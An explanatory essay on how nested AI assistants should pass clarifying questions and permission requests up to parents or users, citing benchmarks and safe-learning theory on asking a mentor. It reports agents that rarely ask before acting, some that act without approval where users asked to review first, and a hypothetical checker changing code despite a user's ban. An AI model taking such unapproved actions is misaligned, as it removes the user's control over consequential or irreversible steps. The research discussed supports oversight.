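Parents can protect the user from many questions by answering them. Suppose each assistant asks its parent instead, and the parent passes on only the share u that it can't answer. A question from depth 3 then reaches the user only if three parents in a row fail to answer it. For the tree of 40, the average number of questions that reach the user is

0.05 × (1 + 3u + 9u² + 27u³)

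If each parent can answer half of the questions it receives, the average number that reach the user falls from 2 to about 0.4, and in the tree of 121 assistants from 6 to about 0.7. Each extra level has three times as many assistants as the one above, but the share of their questions that reaches the user is multiplied by u, the fraction a parent can't answer. The user's load therefore levels off as the tree deepens if parents can answer more than two-thirds of the questions.

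A parent may answer a child's question with a guess. If the child looking for *The Night We Met* had asked whether it was a novel or a song, GPT-5 might well have said it was a song. A parent should answer only from the user's request or from evidence it can point to, and pass the question up if neither contains the answer.

Parents can also combine duplicate questions. If all four checkers need to know whether the program has to run on Windows, the reviewer should ask the user once and send the answer to all of them. It could also save the answer in a shared file for assistants that start later. Waiting to collect questions delays the child that asked first, but the delay matters little if that child has other work. If one child finds the answer, the parent can withdraw the question for everyone.

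### Questions before the split

The root assistant should ask any questions about what the user wants before it divides the task. If it asks afterwards, it has to correct every brief it has already written, and its children have to correct theirs.

An answer can become less useful the later an agent receives it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested single agents on 84 tasks, each missing a piece of information, and supplied that information at different points in the run. It could be the goal (what the agent should produce) or an input, such as which data to use. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded.

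| Missing information | Given at the start | After 10% of the run | After 30% | After 50% | After 70% | After 90% | Never given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, short tasks with tools | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Input, short tasks with tools | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| Goal, software repairs | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |

Gulati and colleagues conclude that an answer about the goal loses nearly all its value after the first 10% of the run. Their results show this for short tasks with tools, but in software repairs even a very late answer helped a great deal. On a third benchmark, of office work, agents succeeded so rarely that timing made no clear difference. Asking early is safer, but how late an answer can come and still help depends on the task. The samples are also small, with 18 to 28 combinations of task and model in each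 row of the table.

By default, models asked late or not at all. In 100 office sessions per model, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52%, with its first question coming 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, with its first question coming 50% of the way through on average, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. More recent models still don't ask often. On tasks that involved finding information, *PersonaCUABench* found that GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 12%, while no other model asked in more than 5%.

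#### Questions worth asking

Many of the questions models ask are useless. Of the 609 questions recorded in *PersonaCUABench*, 53% concerned something the user had already stated, 23% were unrelated to any requirement, and only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out. On the same tasks, runs with a question did better than runs without one for four models and worse for five.

If questions in a task tree were similar, a parent that has the user's original words could answer about half of them and drop another quarter as irrelevant. This is another reason to send questions about information to the parent first.

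In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that models given only instructions either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They therefore trained a model with a reward for useful questions. A second model, kept fixed, estimates the probability of the right answer before and after the user's reply. A question gets a much larger reward if the reply raises that probability from 20% to 80% than if it raises it from 20% to 25%. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way beat the strongest competing method, which used a larger model, on three sets of ambiguous questions.

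### Children that question their parents

There is little experimental evidence on children asking their parents for help, partly because most systems don't let them. In *Hermes* (2026), a paper on a reasoning system that shares its name with the Nous Research agent, a child at the maximum depth receives only its task and returns only a short report. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends that every brief state when the child should stop and report uncertainty. The parent can then start another child with a better brief, but the new child may have to repeat some of the first one's work.

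*ScopeAct* (2026), a system for operating phones, gives one agent a more direct way to get help from another. A reasoning agent gives a smaller goal to a second agent, which chooses what to tap or type. If the second agent can't proceed reliably, it returns the signal BREAK. The reasoning agent then takes over the decision after looking at the current screen, the actions so far and the reason for the interruption. The second agent doesn't need to phrase a question well, because the reasoning agent can see what went wrong.

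The closest experiment to a child questioning its parent uses a third model to ask the questions. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentAsk*, first examined 824 records of agents working in teams and sorted the errors they found in handoffs:

- 37% were wrong or distorted intermediate results.
- 29% were missing details, such as a unit or a condition.
- 27% were unclear references, where two agents used a name or variable differently.
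- 7% were tasks given to an agent that was unsuited to them.

They then trained a small model to read each handoff and decide whether to ask a question, whom to ask, and what to say. They added it to four existing team designs in which GPT-4o-mini did the work. Average scores on five tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge rose by 3.3 to 3.5 points. With GPT-5 asking the questions instead, the scores rose by 4.4 to 4.7 points.

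On one mathematics test, most of the gain from questioning the workers didn't require a stronger model. The score rose from 93.3 to 94.6 when GPT-4o-mini questioned other copies of itself, and to 95.1 when GPT-5 asked the questions. Some of GPT-5's benefit may still have come from a stronger model spotting the workers' mistakes. A single question resolved 83% of the cases with missing details, but only 58% of those with unclear references.

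These results don't show that a child would ask for help when it should. The extra model only had to look for faulty handoffs, while a child has a task to finish and may see nothing wrong with its brief. The child that looked up Lord Huron's song had no reason to doubt its brief, but the one that searched for a film called *The Calamity Club* kept finding a novel instead. A child could follow a simple rule and ask its parent whenever its evidence contradicts the brief, but Stojanovska and colleagues didn't test one.

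### Asking for permission

Requests for permission should go to the user, because a parent assistant that approves them can authorise something based on its own misunderstanding. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested whether ten models make such requests when they should, using 156 short scenarios.

In one scenario, the user asks the model to tidy up automatically created files in their downloads. The model could put a thumbnail image in the trash, which is reasonable because the user can restore it for 30 days. Deleting it permanently is riskier, although the instruction is the same. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. Most of the scenarios are in pairs that differ in one way: whether the user requested the action, how much is at stake, whether the action is reversible, or who will see it.

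Every model acted 78 to 100 percentage points less often when the user hadn't requested the action. Making the action irreversible reduced the rate by 17 to 63 points, and raising the stakes reduced it by 0 to 65. Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference. The figures for reversibility and stakes are rough because some pairs changed more than one thing.

Pochampally then gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. All ten asked the user less often when acting than when judging a proposed action. The rate of asking fell from 47.5% to 4.2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and from 40.0% to 6.7% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. The models could ask at any point, but nothing in the task mentioned permission, and each had to come up with the action itself. The test doesn't show which of these differences caused the drop. Whatever the cause, a developer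 can't use an agent's judgments of proposed actions to find out how often it will ask when acting.

Agreement with people's judgements was an unreliable measure too. A crude rule that looked for risky words agreed with the majority of three student annotators on 69% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models. Yet its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 matched pairs. (The annotators themselves disagreed a good deal, and almost half of their majority verdicts were two to one.)

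Explicit rules helped. When a written policy determined the right decision, the three models that Pochampally tested got 97–100% right. In *PersonaCUABench*, agents asked in 78% of cases where the user had asked to review the action first, compared with 16% where the user had told them to act. But they still failed to ask in 22% of the review cases, so for reserved actions, a program that checks every tool call, as the Source remedy in MasDrift did, is safer than relying on each child to ask.

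#### What a yes covers

When a model stopped to ask, Pochampally replied "Yes, go ahead with that action." After simple requests for permission, the model went on to act in 117 of 120 cases. A plain yes doesn't tell the model which of two files to delete, for example, and the reply worked less well for questions that mixed permission with a request for information (75%), offered an alternative (65%) or asked about timing (33%).

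In a task tree, several assistants may pass the question up and the reply down, so an unclear reply can do more damage. If a child asks, "Should I pay the March invoice now or wait for the corrected one?", its parent might shorten this to "May we pay the invoice?" The user's yes could then authorise the wrong payment. A request for permission should name one action and its exact target, and reach the user in the child's words. The parent can group requests, for example by listing twelve payments for the user to approve, but that approval shouldn't cover a thirteenth.

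Users also need to know which settings apply to the children. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, three of the parent's permission modes in Claude Code override a child's own mode, and an interactive session normally starts in one of these three. A child that a user has set up to ask before every change may therefore make changes without asking.

These checks are still needed even when a person answers the assistant's questions about missing facts. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimated that agents would complete more tasks if they received the information they asked for, but that the answers would do little to stop them from breaking the user's constraints.

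### What asking can guarantee

Other researchers study what an agent can guarantee if it is allowed to ask for help. For example, an agent might face two buttons it has never pressed, one leading to a good outcome forever and the other to disaster. It can't learn which is which by trial and error, because a mistake would be permanent. No method can be safe without outside help or prior knowledge.

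Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, give the agent a *mentor*. At each step, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks, in which case it learns what the mentor would do. Each action has some probability μ of avoiding catastrophe at that step. Over T steps, the agent's chance of avoiding it altogether is

μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

Small risks therefore add up over a long run, as small error rates do in a large tree. Plaut and colleagues measure the agent's *regret*, which is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. They want regret to approach zero over long runs while the agent asks for help less and less often.

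The first result is that an agent cannot, in general, avoid catastrophe while rarely asking its mentor for help. Suppose the possible situations fall into a huge number of groups, and advice about one group reveals nothing about the others. An agent that rarely asks will get no advice about most groups, so it has to guess in them. Each wrong guess may add only a small risk, but over enough steps these risks make catastrophe almost certain, even if the mentor would have avoided it every time.

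#### When the guarantee holds

The goal becomes achievable under two main assumptions. The mentor's behaviour has to follow a pattern that a standard learning algorithm could learn if mistakes were harmless. Advice also has to carry over between similar situations, which Plaut and colleagues call *local generalization*. If m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, they require that

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

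for some fixed number L. In other words, using advice from situation x′ in situation x costs little safety if the two are close together.

The agent occasionally asks the mentor for help at random moments and uses the answers to get better at predicting the mentor's choices. Before it acts, it also compares its situation with earlier ones in which the mentor recommended the same action, and asks if even the closest is too different. Learning makes wrong choices rare, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits the harm each one can do. Plaut and colleagues proved that, with this method, both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks approach zero as runs get longer.

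A safe agent could meet this standard without being useful. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to agents that must also do their job well, in settings where an action can permanently change what is possible later. Such an agent's average performance approaches the mentor's, and it still needs help less and less often.

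The decline in questions can be extremely slow, however. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the limit that Plaut and colleagues proved on the share of steps with a question shrinks roughly in proportion to

T^(−1/(2n+2))

If we leave out the other factors in the formula, this comes to about 3% over a million steps when n is 1, 10% when n is 2, and 53% when n is 10. A realistic description of a coding project would need far more than ten numbers. Giving the agent examples of the mentor's decisions in advance could reduce the number of questions considerably, but Plaut and colleagues left this for later work and say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

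The guarantee also depends on the mentor's judgment, because if the mentor approves dangerous actions, the agent will take them. It requires the agent to measure perfectly how similar two situations are, which no current method can do reliably.

#### Mentors and task trees

The theory supports sharing the user's answers, as suggested above. Plaut and colleagues' agent needs fewer questions over time because it keeps a record of the advice it receives. Forty isolated assistants with empty context windows have no such record, so each would have to start asking from the beginning. A shared file of answers would let one child's question help the rest, provided each answer came with a description of the situation it applied to.

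Other assumptions in the theory fit a task tree badly. The mentor answers immediately and serves one agent, whereas a user may be asleep or busy with another child's question. The theory also assumes that the agent can see everything relevant about its situation, but a child sees only what its brief and tools reveal. If a checker's brief leaves out the user's ban on changing code, a crash will look just like many others that the checker was right to fix. A checker that asks only in unfamiliar situations would then fix the crash without asking.
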